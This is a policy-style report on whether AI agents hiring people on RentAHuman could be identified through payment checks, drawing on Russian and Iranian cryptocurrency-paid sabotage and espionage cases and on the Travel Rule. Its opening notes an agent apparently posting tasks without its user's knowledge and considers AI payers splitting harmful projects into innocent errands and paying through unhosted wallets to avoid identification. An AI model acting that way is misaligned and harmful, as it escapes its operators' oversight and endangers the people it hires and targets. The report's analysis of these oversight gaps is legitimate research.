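Nobody has established that AI agents posted any of the 99 programmatic bounties on RentAHuman. The bounties came from only 28 accounts, and a person can write a script that posts tasks through an API. The count could also be too low, since software can post through an ordinary web browser and look like a person.

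Mehta and Deshkumar found good evidence of automation. One MCP account posted 20 bounties, typically 28 seconds apart, under three display names. Some bounties asked helpers to send results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake more likely to come from a badly configured program than from a person. This suggests that software wrote or submitted the bounties, but it doesn't show who set the software's goals.

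The best candidates for an AI acting on its own are odd cases. An account called "Clawdia" asked for someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Another, "Bubo Dangerson", offered $90 for a robot shell design and explained, "I need a body." An account called "Cursor Agent" posted seven software and design tasks, apparently from inside a code editor and possibly without its user's knowledge. The researchers say they cannot rule out a human operator behind any of the MCP accounts.

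Reporters were more sceptical. According to Becher, Rogers found that people at start-ups were closely directing supposedly independent bots to promote their products. Artificial Studio (2026), a software vendor's blog, summarises an investigation by Eva Wolfangel in the German newspaper Die Zeit and concludes that the story of agents managing human workers was untrue. The blog's account is second-hand and comes from a company with its own products to sell, but it agrees with what Rogers saw.

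Who paid the $600 matters more than who wrote the bounty. An agent on a standard account can choose the helper and write the instructions by itself, but somebody has to pay on the Stripe page, and under the developer instructions for booking a service, the operator is expected to do this. An agent that holds card details could perhaps complete the page too, but the payment would still be tied to a named cardholder.

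### Who has to check the payer

An Iranian attorney writing in JURIST points out that an AI agent cannot be a party to a contract because it has no legal identity. The helper's contract must instead be with the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, or the platform, and courts have not said which. Criminal law has a similar gap, since guilt usually depends on what someone intended or knew, and an agent with a broad goal may give an unlawful instruction that its owner never saw.

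Checking identity is a separate duty, and who must do it depends mainly on who holds the money. With a card, the bank and Stripe already have their own duties. With USDC, it depends on whether RentAHuman counts as a crypto service provider under FATF's standards. If RentAHuman held the coins in escrow itself, it would look much like one and should know who its payers are. If a licensed provider held them instead, that provider would have to check.

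US law may be more lenient. FinCEN's rules exempt a business from money-transmitter duties if it moves money only as an integral part of another service that it sells, and a marketplace could argue that escrow for errands qualifies. Even if exempt, RentAHuman, which is based in San Francisco, would still have to comply with sanctions law. The site appears to screen helpers for sanctions purposes. When the JURIST commentator signed up from Iran, he got a message that bounties were not available in his country. He objects that such filters block far more people than sanctions law requires. An agent, however, can register with a name and an email address, neither of which shows the payer's country.

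There is a good case for making the marketplace responsible, because it can see every task that an account posts, while each helper sees only their own. The commentator describes how a payer could divide the surveillance of one person into small errands that look innocent to each worker. A business that knew the payer and could read all the errands together might notice, although this would be less likely if the payer used several accounts. The main argument against making the marketplace responsible is that payers could move to a rival such as *Human Pages*, which already lets agents hire people and pays in USDC by default.

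Mehta and Deshkumar propose that the site label automated posters accurately and require a person's approval for risky bounties. A helper would learn from the label that software had posted the job, but not whose software it was. Another hiring platform, OpenTrain, already requires human approval for payments. According to its *Credits and Billing*, a human must load the account by card and confirm every payment that an agent starts. An AI acting without a human could not send the $600 through OpenTrain, but someone who wants an agent to hire people unsupervised has little reason to use it.

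## People paid in cryptocurrency by Russian and Iranian intelligence

Few of the tasks on RentAHuman clearly came from an AI acting alone, and most were trivial. Russian and Iranian intelligence operations provide better evidence of how an unseen payer can put strangers to work. In the past few years, handlers for both states have recruited people in Europe and Israel, mostly over messaging apps. The tasks range from photographing a shop to setting fire to a warehouse, and the handlers often pay in cryptocurrency.

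The payers in these cases are people, but most recruits see only a username, some instructions, and coins from an unfamiliar address, as an AI's helper would. Police also have far more reason to look for these payers than for someone who paid for an ordinary $600 errand. If payment checks can expose hidden payers at all, they should therefore do so in these cases.

### What Russian recruiters offer and what they pay

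The main source on the Russian money is *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, published in January 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on interviews at blockchain analytics firms and a November 2025 workshop in Warsaw, which RUSI held with the Polish Institute of International Affairs for police, academics, investigative journalists and policy experts. RUSI's researchers do not name the participants, and they acknowledge gaps in the financial data and doubts about who ordered some attacks. Several of their figures come only from one unnamed person.

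RUSI studied low-level attacks on mostly civilian targets, including arson, vandalism and the filming done to prepare for them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled many Russian diplomats, which left Russia with fewer intelligence officers there. Its services now rely on "disposable agents", ordinary people who take a single job through an app such as Telegram and get no protection if it goes wrong.

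Recruiters have offered a few dollars for graffiti, $400 for installing a camera and up to $10,000 for murder. Most payments that workshop participants described were between a few hundred and a few thousand euros. One participant said recruiters often offer Ukrainians about a tenth of what they pay people in Western Europe.

Recruits are usually motivated by money. A former Polish intelligence officer said it was the main motive in about 95% of Polish recruitment cases. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), covers 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators since February 2022 and reaches a similar conclusion. All but one of the recruits who supported the Kremlin were also motivated by payment. Handlers tended to start with simple tasks for very small sums, then raise both the pay and the seriousness of the tasks over time.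 About half the perpetrators travelled to the target country for the job, and most of those who did received only a few hundred euros.

Journalists who posed as job seekers were offered similar or higher pay. In OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024), an investigation by several European outlets, a recruiter on Telegram offered $10,000 or more per mission, payable in cryptocurrency once the job was done. The recruiter's account had "Bot" in its name, but only the opening menus were automated, and a person apparently wrote the rest. The Insider's *Telegram recruiters seek saboteurs in EU countries, offering $3,000 for arson attacks* summarises a 2026 test by the Russian-language outlet Vot Tak, in which recruiters offered $1,500 to $3,000 for arson and one specified cryptocurrency. These figures are only offers, and the recruiters had reason to exaggerate.

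Many recruits never received what they were promised. RUSI calls non-payment frequent in one place and reports it in "several cases" in another, but gives no percentage. Its clearest example is the 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius in 2024. His handlers had promised him €10,000 but gave him a used car.

The IKEA case shows that when payment comes after the task, blocking it is too late to stop the task. Freezing the €10,000 would not have saved the shop. It might discourage the next recruit if word spread that the money never arrives, and RUSI's participants want campaigns to tell potential recruits this.

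Cryptocurrency has not replaced cash. Participants described couriers carrying money across borders, lawyers and other intermediaries handling it, and transfers through the bank accounts of Russians' European acquaintances, who withdrew the money inside the EU. A state has people to do this, but an AI without human associates would have to hire them and would again need a way to pay someone.

RUSI considers cryptocurrency the most common way to pay saboteurs. The experts it consulted attribute this more to convenience than to secrecy, since anyone can open a wallet and send small payments abroad cheaply. They found that the payers' anonymity came mostly from informal brokers who pass money from the intelligence service to the recruit.

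### Laken Pavan's two payments

The best-documented case is Laken Pavan, a 17-year-old Canadian. The Reuters investigation *The Bitcoin trail revealing how Russia pressured a teen to spy* (Saito, Koper and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 1,400 pages of Polish court documents, including over 300 messages between Pavan and his handler.

Pavan flew to Moscow in April 2024 and went on to Russian-occupied Donetsk, hoping to join the Russian army. The army would not take him before he turned 18. Men from the FSB, Russia's security service, detained and questioned him. He told Polish prosecutors that they offered him Russian citizenship and a flat, and threatened to kill him if he refused to work for them. They introduced him to a handler he knew only as "Slon" ("elephant"). He told police that he received $2,000 in cash before he left Donetsk.

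In mid-May he reached Copenhagen, where he ran short of money and spent days asking Slon for bitcoin. About $130 arrived on 20 May, and more the next day. He flew to Warsaw, and a couple of days later, drunk and frightened, he asked a hotel receptionist to call the police, and confessed. He pleaded guilty to helping Russian intelligence, and in December 2024 a Polish court sentenced him to 20 months. Nothing in the court documents indicates that he ever passed on sensitive information.

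RUSI's shorter account of the case differs from the Reuters one in several details, but their figures for the bitcoin payments are compatible. Saito and colleagues write that the two payments were worth more than $500, while RUSI gives roughly $600. *Crypto Clues in the Teen Spy Case*, by Global Ledger, the firm that traced the payments for Reuters, also gives roughly $600. RUSI doesn't mention the cash that Pavan says he received. If his account is right, the cash was worth more than three times as much as the bitcoin, and no exchange or blockchain could have recorded it.

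RUSI also writes that the funds came from a mining pool, a group of computer owners who share the new bitcoin they earn by maintaining the network's ledger. The trail is longer than that. Working backwards from Pavan, Global Ledger found these steps:

1. Pavan's wallet received bitcoin from two wallets, both of which he said were Slon's.
2. Those two wallets had just received similar amounts from two intermediary wallets.
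3. The intermediaries had received bitcoin worth hundreds of thousands of dollars from one large wallet, which has handled more than $600 million since June 2022.
4. The large wallet's funds came from F2Pool, a mining pool, and Cobo, a company that provides wallets to other businesses.

A second tracing firm, Recoveris, followed the payments back to the large wallet. The trail fits Pavan's testimony that Slon said each time that his own account needed topping up first. Global Ledger flagged the large wallet as potentially under FSB control but could not confirm this, and Reuters could not identify the owner.

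Global Ledger sees signs of laundering in how the sender split the funds, combined them with larger flows and passed them through intermediate wallets. RUSI reports that nobody in the case used a mixer, a service that pools many people's coins to break the trail. These descriptions can both be true. The disagreement is about how much the pattern proves, since exchanges and payment companies also routinely pool and divide their customers' money.

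Global Ledger traced a third payment to Pavan's wallet, of about $74, which he had labelled as coming from his mother. It had passed through more than 15 wallets. Global Ledger suggests that someone else might have sent it under her name, but also that an ordinary payment service might have produced the same trail. Saito and colleagues report that Pavan had messaged his mother for money, which makes the ordinary explanation more likely. Ago Ambur, a former head of Estonia's cybercrime police, told them that wallets and transaction patterns alone were not enough to show that Russian services were behind the payments. He compared such evidence to finding the right type of knife at a crime scene with no fingerprints on it.

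RUSI writes that Pavan had to travel to Poland to cash out, which his messages support in part. He told Slon that Denmark had no bitcoin cash machines and that it would be easier to get cash in Poland, where prices were also lower, but he proposed Poland himself. RUSI's description of him as recruited for reconnaissance in Poland is too narrow. He testified that the FSB originally instructed him to travel around Europe taking photographs, and later to enlist in the Ukrainian army.

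The difficulty of cashing out was part of the reason Pavan moved from one country to another within a day, but it did not stop the payment. Pavan gave the police his name himself; they did not get it from an exchange or cash desk.

Pavan is also an imperfect model for a stranger hired online. He had been detained, had met his handler, who drove him to the bus station in Donetsk, and had reason to fear the people he worked for. An AI could send instructions and bitcoin remotely, as his handlers later did, but it could not detain him first.

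### Three saboteurs and one broker

RUSI's other detailed case more closely resembles anonymous hiring. Three saboteurs in Europe who worked for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, each received around $1,000 in USDT from the same wallet. Analysts traced the payments to one upstream source, probably a broker in Ukraine who exchanged cash for cryptocurrency. The account comes from a single workshop participant in the tracing industry, and RUSI gives no names, dates or targets, so outsiders cannot check it.

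If a GRU officer or a courier handed banknotes to a broker like this and the broker sent the USDT, the wallet belonged to the broker, and the officer would not appear on the blockchain. Police who identified the wallet's owner would have the name of a business. To identify the payer, they would then need the business to have kept records of its customers or to be able to describe them.

RUSI sees an opportunity in the broker's careless use of one wallet for three operatives. Once police know about the first saboteur, they could easily look up who else the wallet paid on the public ledger, and perhaps find the others before they act. But a broker has other customers. If the wallet had also paid 300 unconnected people that month, police would have a list of 303 addresses and would need other information to pick out the three operatives.

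They would also need names for the addresses, from an exchange or a cash desk where the recipients sold their coins. The method works only if the broker keeps using the same wallet, and changing wallets takes just a few clicks. It is still the most promising use of payment data in RUSI's paper, because one arrest could lead to a saboteur whom nobody yet suspects.

### The Israeli prosecutions

Israeli prosecutors have charged at least 60 Israelis with spying for Iran since 2023, according to a CNN count reported in IBTimes UK's *At Least 60 Israelis Have Now Been Charged With Spying for Iran* (2026). New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* (2026) cites a count of at least 70 arrests by the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. That number is higher at least partly because police do not charge everyone they arrest. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security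 service, reported 25 indictments and 120 thwarted Iranian espionage incidents in 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post.

The first case to draw wide attention, in September 2024, was that of a 72-year-old man accused of entering Iran twice and discussing attacks with Iranian agents there (Crissy, 2026, *Iran's Israeli spy network*). Recruitment has since moved online. According to New Lines Magazine, nearly all the suspects in Haaretz's count met their handlers through social media, mainly Telegram, and were paid in cryptocurrency. Most were young and poor, and none appeared to have an ideological motive.

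The early tasks were often so dull that a recruit could miss their purpose. One young man had to buy a packet of cigarettes and photograph it, and another had to film a hotel lobby. Haaretz concluded that most of the suspects were "clueless" and thought they had found ordinary work. Yet Yosef and Liebermann report in *Jewish American charged in Israel with spying for Iran for $1,400* that several sites recruits had allegedly filmed went on to be targets of Iranian missiles in the past year. A commentator raised the same danger about RentAHuman, where a payer can split a harmful project into errands that each look innocent.

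The table lists payments alleged in named cases. The amounts are small for espionage but mostly above the "few hundred dollars at most" that New Lines Magazine gives as typical. Two rows draw on *Three Israeli Citizens Arrested for Spying on Behalf of Iran*, by the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, and *التجسس لصالح إيران .. اعتقال إسرائيليين زورا وثائق استخباراتية عن تل أبيب وطهران*, a report by the Egyptian news outlet Sada El-Balad.

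| Accused | Alleged payment | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lavon, 21, an American student | About $1,379 in cryptocurrency, from two handlers | Yosef and Liebermann |
| Tamerlan Amshukov, 26, and Alina Kushnirenko, 24 | About $4,450 in cryptocurrency, with $2,300 more left unpaid | The Jerusalem Post |
| Sagi Haik, 19 | Over 60,000 shekels (about $20,000) through a wallet app, and 16,900 shekels (about $5,600) to his bank account | Sada El-Balad |
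| Raz Cohen, an air-defence reservist | About $1,000 in cryptocurrency for one piece of information | IBTimes UK |
| Dmitri Cohen, 28 | About $500 in cryptocurrency per task | TRM Labs |

The dollar figures for Haik use the exchange rate in CNN's July report. These cases are accusations, and Lavon's lawyer disputes the indictment. The sample probably overrepresents large sums, because reporters are more likely to cover bigger cases. If prosecutors are right that Raz Cohen passed on details of how Israel's missile defences work, his case contradicts Haaretz's finding that none of the suspects had access to classified information.

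Amshukov and Kushnirenko's case shows how such an arrangement develops. According to prosecutors, a Telegram user called "Rafael" offered Amshukov money in late 2025 to film a restaurant. Kushnirenko warned him that it could be connected to terrorism, and he did not do it. Some months later, another profile offered him a commission to withdraw and deliver money, which he also did not do. He then agreed to film addresses and track people. Between April and July 2026, the couple allegedly filmed homes in four towns, a shopping centre and the port of Eilat. When the handler disliked the picture quality, he sent $1,200 for a better phone. When police arrested the couple in July, the handler owed them $2,300.

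The offer to deliver cash matters because a payer with one recruit who can get cash can use that person to pay others, who then need neither a wallet nor an exchange account. An identity check would reveal only the first recruit.

In Haik's case, the same handler used two kinds of payment. Some of the money went to his bank account, so the bank knew from the start who was receiving it. Prosecutors allege that some of this money came from a company's account that Iranian operatives, or people working for them, had hacked, which would give the company a reason to call the police.

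These payers were also easy to cheat. Haik allegedly had another man use AI to forge documents about Israeli and American plans to attack Iran. Ynet's *Israeli brothers arrested on suspicion of spying for Iran for crypto payments* reports that two brothers are suspected of taking more than 100,000 shekels (about $33,000) while supplying false names of Mossad agents, some of whom did not exist. A payer who never meets the helper has few ways to verify work beyond a photograph or video, and an AI would have the same difficulty.

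Recruiters partly make up for this by identifying the helper. Lavon allegedly sent his second handler a selfie with a picture of his passport, and Haik sent copies of his passport and driving licence. Russia's recruiters ask for similar documents. The undercover journalists in the OCCRP investigation sent a fake ID, and the conversation continued. A payer may therefore have a recruit's name and photograph, which it could use to threaten them, while the recruit knows the payer only by a nickname.

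### How the police found the suspects

None of the cases whose origins are public began with an exchange or bank reporting a suspicious payment. Pavan called the police. In Latvia, investigators tracked down a network of paid saboteurs after the discovery of a handler's written instructions, according to The Insider. Police arrested the two Israeli brothers after "intelligence received" the previous month, which could mean an informant, an intercepted message or, conceivably, financial data. The Jerusalem Post does not report what prompted the joint Shin Bet and police investigation that led to Amshukov and Kushnirenko.

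The absence of a known financial alert is limited evidence that there were none, because security services rarely disclose how a case began and have good reason to hide a method that works. Some of the 120 incidents the Shin Bet thwarted could have been detected through a payment.

RUSI's findings, however, are consistent with the public cases. It reports that authorities typically identify handlers' wallets only after arrests, which makes it "nearly impossible" to follow the financing chain in advance. This conclusion draws on interviews with blockchain analytics providers. Those firms sell tracing to governments and would gain from claiming it can do more, so their admission carries some weight.

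McGlynn, a consultant who works with RUSI, argues in the June 2026 opinion article *Why banks need guidance on Russian sabotage financing* that the signs are nearly invisible to a compliance team, which explains why alerts are rare. The amounts are low, the people involved often have clean records, and no crime is apparent when the money moves. Banks and exchanges designed their monitoring mainly to catch criminals hiding the proceeds of past crimes, whereas a sabotage payment may come from a clean source and be meant for a future crime.

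According to McGlynn, neither FATF nor the UK's National Economic Crime Centre has issued businesses a warning or a list of typical patterns for sabotage payments, and the standard forms for reporting suspicious activity have no way to flag them. A compliance officer who suspected sabotage would have to describe it as something else. McGlynn has a professional interest in more guidance, but his claim is easy to check and filling the gap would cost little.

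Alerts can work, as FATF's French and Indian cases showed, but the French provider had found a link to sanctioned wallets and the Indian exchange had hundreds of accounts that behaved alike. Neither condition applied to Pavan, whose two payments came from wallets that nobody had listed, and neither would apply to a single helper selling $600 in stablecoins.

The speed of payment is another obstacle. Slon's bitcoin reached Pavan within about a minute of the message announcing it. Kinga Redlowska, who co-wrote RUSI's paper, says in RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) that money moves quickly while legal and cross-border cooperation is slow. Police, tracing firms and intelligence agencies also hold different pieces of the evidence, and RUSI found no standard channel for combining them. A tracing firm may know that one wallet has paid three strangers $1,000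 each without knowing that police have just arrested one of them.

### What tracing adds after an arrest

According to TRM Labs, Israeli authorities confirmed that payments to suspects in the June 2025 arrests were traceable on the blockchain and formed part of the evidence. Prosecutors also listed cryptocurrency-wallet records in their evidence against Amshukov and Kushnirenko, along with phone data, videos and security-camera footage.

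Wallet records are useful to prosecutors because suspects cannot erase them. Amshukov allegedly deleted most of his correspondence with the handler from his phone, but the blockchain would still show the time and amount of each payment, which investigators could compare with the dates of the filming. Payments that repeatedly follow tasks are hard to explain as gifts or trading profits.

But the records only become evidence once police know which wallet belongs to the suspect, and in these cases they could get that from a phone or a confession. An address is also weak proof of who was using it at a given time. Pavan's wallet kept receiving bitcoin in June 2024, while he was in custody, and Global Ledger suspects that someone else may have controlled it by then. In the Israeli case, prosecutors also had the couple's admissions, which probably did more than the records to show that they knew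 whom they were working for.

TRM Labs' claim and RUSI's finding are compatible because the ledger helps to convict recruits whom police have already found, but has done much less to identify the people who paid them. Two specialist firms and a team of Reuters reporters could follow Pavan's trail only to a wallet with no known owner. In a case described in Slidstvo.Info's *In Ukraine, Contract Saboteurs Fuel Propaganda About a Pro-Moscow Resistance*, Ukrainian investigators could not identify the handler who paid a recruit in cryptocurrency under what they believe was a false name.

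British police have traced such payments somewhat further up the chain. Bloomberg's *Cash-for-Crypto Laundromat Used to Fund Marsalek’s UK Spy Ring* (2025) reports that Russian intelligence used a money-laundering network, which swapped cash for cryptocurrency, to help fund six Bulgarians spying in Britain. The National Crime Agency had already shut the network down and named the businesswoman who ran it, but it disclosed the link to the spy ring only after the Bulgarians were convicted. This supports RUSI's view that brokers are the place to look. A laundering network serves many customers, so it leaves a large trail even when each payment to a spy is small. Finding this network still took an investigation into billions of dollars, and the investigation identified an intermediary, as a successful trace of the three saboteurs' USDT probably would.

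TRM Labs raises another possibility, that Israel obtained customer records from Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Hackers breached Nobitex six days before the June 2025 arrests were announced, and its records could match a payer's wallet to a name if the payer had an account there. TRM Labs says no direct evidence links the breach to the arrests. An exchange's identity checks help only investigators who can get its records, and an Iranian exchange will not answer a lawful request from Israel.

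Slon could stay in Russia, beyond the reach of Polish police, whereas an AI payer's computers may be in a country willing to cooperate with them. But a colleague or a defector may eventually betray a handler who pays dozens of recruits, while an AI that keeps its own wallet might have no colleagues who could betray it.

### Recruits who refused

Payment checks stopped none of the tasks in the documented cases, but the recruits stopped several. Kushnirenko's warning ended the first approach to Amshukov. He later turned back from a closed naval port because he was afraid. Lavon blocked his first handler and refused to give the second the names of his fellow students. In a case similar to Raz Cohen's, IBTimes UK describes another reservist who allegedly filmed military bases for his handler but did not carry out a request to kill his own commander for about $33,000.

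Their caution was unreliable, because they allegedly went on with other work. Amshukov and Kushnirenko told investigators they had realised during the Eilat trip that they were working for Iran, and they carried on. Digital Money Box's *Russia offered crypto to firebomb Sir Keir Starmer's home, report*, a secondary account of reports by the BBC and two newspapers, describes a recruit in London who began by putting up posters for an unseen Telegram user. The user then reportedly offered him £3,000 in USDT to set fire to property linked to the British prime minister. A jury convicted the recruit in 2026 of conspiracy to commit arson.

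Recruits tended to balk when a task was plainly dangerous or involved someone they knew. They get no such warning from an errand such as collecting a parcel or photographing a building, or from a $600 payment sent from an address they have never seen.

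## The Travel Rule

In Laken Pavan's case, two tracing firms followed the bitcoin back to a large wallet but could not identify its owner. Regulators created the Travel Rule to spare investigators that kind of search. It requires providers to collect the names of the sender and recipient and pass them on. If the rule covered every payment, the helper's exchange would have the payer's name by the time the $600 arrived.

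FinCEN introduced the Travel Rule in 1995 for transfers between financial institutions, according to *US Crypto Travel Rule* (2026), a history by 21 Analytics, which sells compliance software. FinCEN's *Funds "Travel" Regulations* (2010) explains that investigators had run into incomplete records and institutions that could not produce records in time. FATF has a similar standard for wire transfers, which it extended to crypto service providers in June 2019.

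The rule helps police mainly after the event. Under the US version, the businesses keep the details and pass them to the government only when an authority asks for them or when one of the businesses reports a transfer as suspicious.

### What has to travel, and when

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1113* (2023) has applied to crypto transfers since December 2024 and sets out the duties in most detail. For the sender, the provider needs a name, a wallet address and any account number. It also needs either a postal address with identity-document and customer numbers, or a date and place of birth. For the recipient, it needs only the name, wallet address and any account number. A transfer between two providers then goes like this:

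1. The sender's provider checks the sender's details against a reliable independent source, such as an identity document. If it did so when the customer opened the account, it need not repeat the check.
2. It sends both sets of details to the recipient's provider, either before the coins move or at the same moment. The details go by a separate secure message, so they don't appear on the public blockchain.
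3. The recipient's provider looks for gaps in the details and verifies the recipient's name before it releases the coins.
4. If something is missing, it must either refuse or return the transfer, or ask for the missing details before it releases the coins. If another provider keeps sending incomplete details, it must take action, which can start with a warning and end with cutting that provider off, and must report the failures to the authorities.
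5. Both providers keep the records for five years, and a member state can extend this by up to five more.

The US rule requires less. The sender's institution must pass on the sender's name, address and account number, along with the amount and date. It must include the recipient's name only if it has received one. It can't let a customer use a code name or pseudonym, so it could not accept "Slon", the name Pavan's handler went by, as an account holder's name.

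### Thresholds

FATF's recommended threshold is $1,000 or €1,000. For smaller crypto transfers, its guidance still expects providers to pass on the sender's and recipient's names and wallet addresses, but they need not verify them unless something looks suspicious. FATF revised the recommendation behind the rule in 2025 but kept the $1,000 threshold (Mayer Brown, 2025).

The US threshold is three times as high, at $3,000. That was still the figure for banks in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Records to be made and retained by banks*, part of the online federal code. It also applies to crypto businesses that count as money transmitters, which FinCEN brought under the existing rule in 2019, according to 21 Analytics. In October 2020, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the threshold to $250 for transfers that cross the US border, according to a summary by lawyers at the firm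 Skadden (Boucher, Fisch and colleagues, 2020). The change would have covered a $600 payment to a helper abroad, but it has not taken effect.

The EU applies the Travel Rule to crypto transfers of any size. Its lawmakers reasoned that a sender could otherwise automatically split a large payment into small ones and spread them over many addresses, some used only once. This would be easier for an AI payer than for most people. For bank transfers, many of the EU's checks apply only above €1,000.

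### The $600 under the rule

The table shows what the Travel Rule adds to a provider's ordinary checks on its own customers.

| Route of the $600 | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Provider to provider | Helper's provider receives the payer's verified name | No names have to travel |
| Unhosted wallet to provider | Helper's provider records whatever name the helper gives for the payer | No Travel Rule record |
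| Peer to peer | Outside the rule | Outside the rule |

If the payer and helper both have accounts at exchanges in the EU, the payer's exchange needs the helper's name before it can send the coins. It will normally have to ask the payer, who must then get the helper's legal name. The helper's exchange receives the payer's name and perhaps date of birth, but the regulation doesn't require it to tell the helper, and it restricts use of the data to preventing money laundering and terrorist financing. The helper could therefore finish the errands knowing only the payer's username.

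If an AI agent ordered the payment, the first exchange would send the account holder's name. The required details don't include whether a person or a program gave the instruction, so the $600 would look to the helper's exchange like an ordinary payment from the agent's owner. The name is also only as reliable as the first exchange's identity check, and some people pass such checks with false documents.

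In the US the same payment falls below the threshold. Each exchange still knows its own customer, so the payer's name is on file at the payer's exchange rather than the helper's. An investigator who started from the helper would have to trace the coins to the payer's exchange and ask it for the name, which could take a long time if that exchange is abroad.

Agent wallets are hard to classify as hosted or unhosted. The EU treats an address as unhosted when it has no link to a crypto service provider or a similar business abroad. Coinbase keeps the private key to its Agentic Wallet, so a regulator might regard the wallet as hosted. In that case, the email address Coinbase collects at sign-up would fall well short of the sender details the EU requires. The argument for hosted status is weaker for Circle, which has only a share of the key to its wallets, and probably fails for MoonPay, which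 has none.

In the second configuration, the agent pays from an unhosted wallet into the helper's exchange account. An EU exchange must obtain the same details about both parties. It has already verified the helper, but it relies on the helper for the payer's details. The helper may know only a username, and in principle the exchange doesn't have to check what the helper tells it.

A careful exchange might decide that a username is not a name, treat the details as incomplete and return the coins. This is one of the few points where the Travel Rule could stop the $600 payment. A less careful exchange would accept whatever the helper entered, unless it had reason to think the details were wrong or the pattern of payments looked odd. Even a username is of some use to police, because the exchange would still have its record if the helper deleted the messages.

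When a transfer to or from an unhosted wallet is worth more than €1,000, the EU also requires the provider to assess whether its own customer owns or controls that wallet. One common method is to have the customer sign a message with the wallet's private key. The check would reveal that a large payment into the helper's account came from somebody else's wallet, but not whose. The regulation doesn't explicitly require the provider to refuse the money in that case. The $600 is too small to trigger the check, as were the smaller sabotage payments described to RUSI.

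The Travel Rule places duties on businesses that transfer money for customers, and the third configuration involves no such business. The EU regulation expressly excludes person-to-person transfers made without a provider. It also excludes businesses that supply only infrastructure, such as internet networks, cloud services and software, as long as they don't make transfers themselves.

The Travel Rule does apply when the helper later moves the coins from their own wallet to their exchange account. The exchange asks who the sender is, and the helper truthfully gives their own name, because they are now both sender and recipient. The form is complete and correct, and the helper would pass an ownership check if the amount called for one, but the payer's name doesn't appear in the record. The exchange can see on the blockchain that another address paid the helper's wallet beforehand, but the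 Travel Rule doesn't require anyone to ask who controlled that address.

### How many countries apply it

FATF surveyed governments between February and June 2026 and published the results in July. Of the 109 jurisdictions that answered the question on the Travel Rule, 91 (83%) had passed a law to implement it, 11 were working on one, and seven had done neither. In 2025, 85 of 117 (73%) had passed a law.

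The rise of ten percentage points comes partly from the smaller number of respondents. Only six more jurisdictions reported a law than in the previous year, and 91 out of the previous year's 117 respondents would have been 78%. Governments reported their own progress, and FATF did not verify their answers. Of the 205 jurisdictions in FATF's global network, 58 did not reply to the survey, and FATF assumes they have made no progress.

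FATF's formal evaluations of member and non-member countries are less favourable. By April 2026, evaluators had rated 149 jurisdictions on the measures that crypto businesses must take against money laundering, including the Travel Rule. Only 43 (29%) met or mostly met the requirements, and 45 did not meet them at all. The comparison is slightly unfair to governments, because the ratings also cover other duties and some date from 2020 or 2021, before many of the laws existed. Still, it suggests that passing a law is easier than meeting FATF's requirements.

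Enforcement is further behind. Of the 91 jurisdictions with a Travel Rule law, 55 (60%) had issued no findings or directives on it and taken no other supervisory or enforcement action. FATF's summary understates this share as "almost half". FATF thinks this is probably because many of the laws are new and supervisors are still setting up. It adds that some may have cases under way or may be working with providers to fix problems.

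Which countries lack the rule matters more for the $600 than how many do. FATF's table of its members and other significant crypto markets covers about 97% of the global market. Most of the listed countries that allow crypto businesses report having the rule. Argentina, Cambodia, Colombia and Vietnam reported not having it, while Kenya, Panama, Russia and Thailand said a law was in progress. The scam compounds in FATF's Indian case were in Cambodia.

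A gap in one country weakens the rule elsewhere, because a name is passed on only if the first provider collects it and the second can receive it. An EU exchange that receives coins from a provider in a country without the rule must still deal with the missing details, and may reject the payment. When it sends coins abroad, it must consider whether the foreign provider can lawfully receive and store the sender's details. Some offshore providers choose their location partly to avoid such duties.

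### Peer-to-peer transfers: rated high risk, rarely measured

Of the 66 jurisdictions that gave FATF a risk rating for peer-to-peer transfers, 58 (88%) rated them high, five medium and three low. Only 31 of 133 jurisdictions (23%) said they collect and assess data on the size of this market, so at least 27 of the 58 that chose "high" did so without such data.

The ratings could still be right, because a government can judge from criminal cases that a channel is dangerous without knowing its size. FATF points out that criminals can place several unhosted wallets between themselves and the nearest wallet that the Travel Rule covers, and that stablecoins settle across borders almost instantly. The money that reached Pavan had passed through a chain of unhosted wallets.

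But without data, a government can't tell how much of the traffic is criminal or how many ordinary users a restriction would affect. It also couldn't tell afterwards whether the restriction had reduced or increased peer-to-peer payments. This makes the argument over unhosted wallets hard to settle.

### The US proposal of 2020

The most ambitious US attempt to bring unhosted wallets into the system came in the last weeks of the first Trump administration, when FinCEN published *Requirements for Certain Transactions Involving Convertible Virtual Currency or Digital Assets* (2020) on 23 December. The proposal would have given banks and money services businesses, which include most US crypto exchanges, new duties when a customer dealt with an unhosted wallet or a wallet hosted by a financial institution in certain foreign jurisdictions.

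The proposal would have required the business to report transactions above $10,000, singly or added together, to FinCEN, much as US banks already report large cash deposits and withdrawals. For transactions above $3,000, the business would have had to verify its own customer's identity and keep a record that included the other party's name and physical address.

The proposal drew a "torrent of comments", according to KYC360's *Checking the Bitcoin Box*, and FinCEN extended the comment period twice. No final rule followed. The Treasury's 2024 regulatory agenda listed the proposal as withdrawn on 12 April 2024, as CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* (2026) notes.

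Even in full force, the rule would not have covered the $600, which was below both thresholds. It would not have covered peer-to-peer transfers either, because it still gave duties only to businesses. Proposals like this one regulate transfers between an unhosted wallet and a provider, though people often describe them as regulating unhosted wallets themselves. The EU's ownership check and Singapore's stricter version also apply to these transfers. Covering a payment between two unhosted wallets would take something like the allow-list planned for the Swiss franc coin.

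### Arguments over going further

Privacy is a more serious objection here than it is for bank transfers, because the ledger is public. A bank that learns who received a transfer learns only about that payment, but an exchange that learns who owns an address can look up every payment the address has ever made or received, and follow future ones. A careless employee or a data breach could expose all of this, along with the owner's home address. The owner may not be the exchange's customer, and so may never have agreed to its terms.

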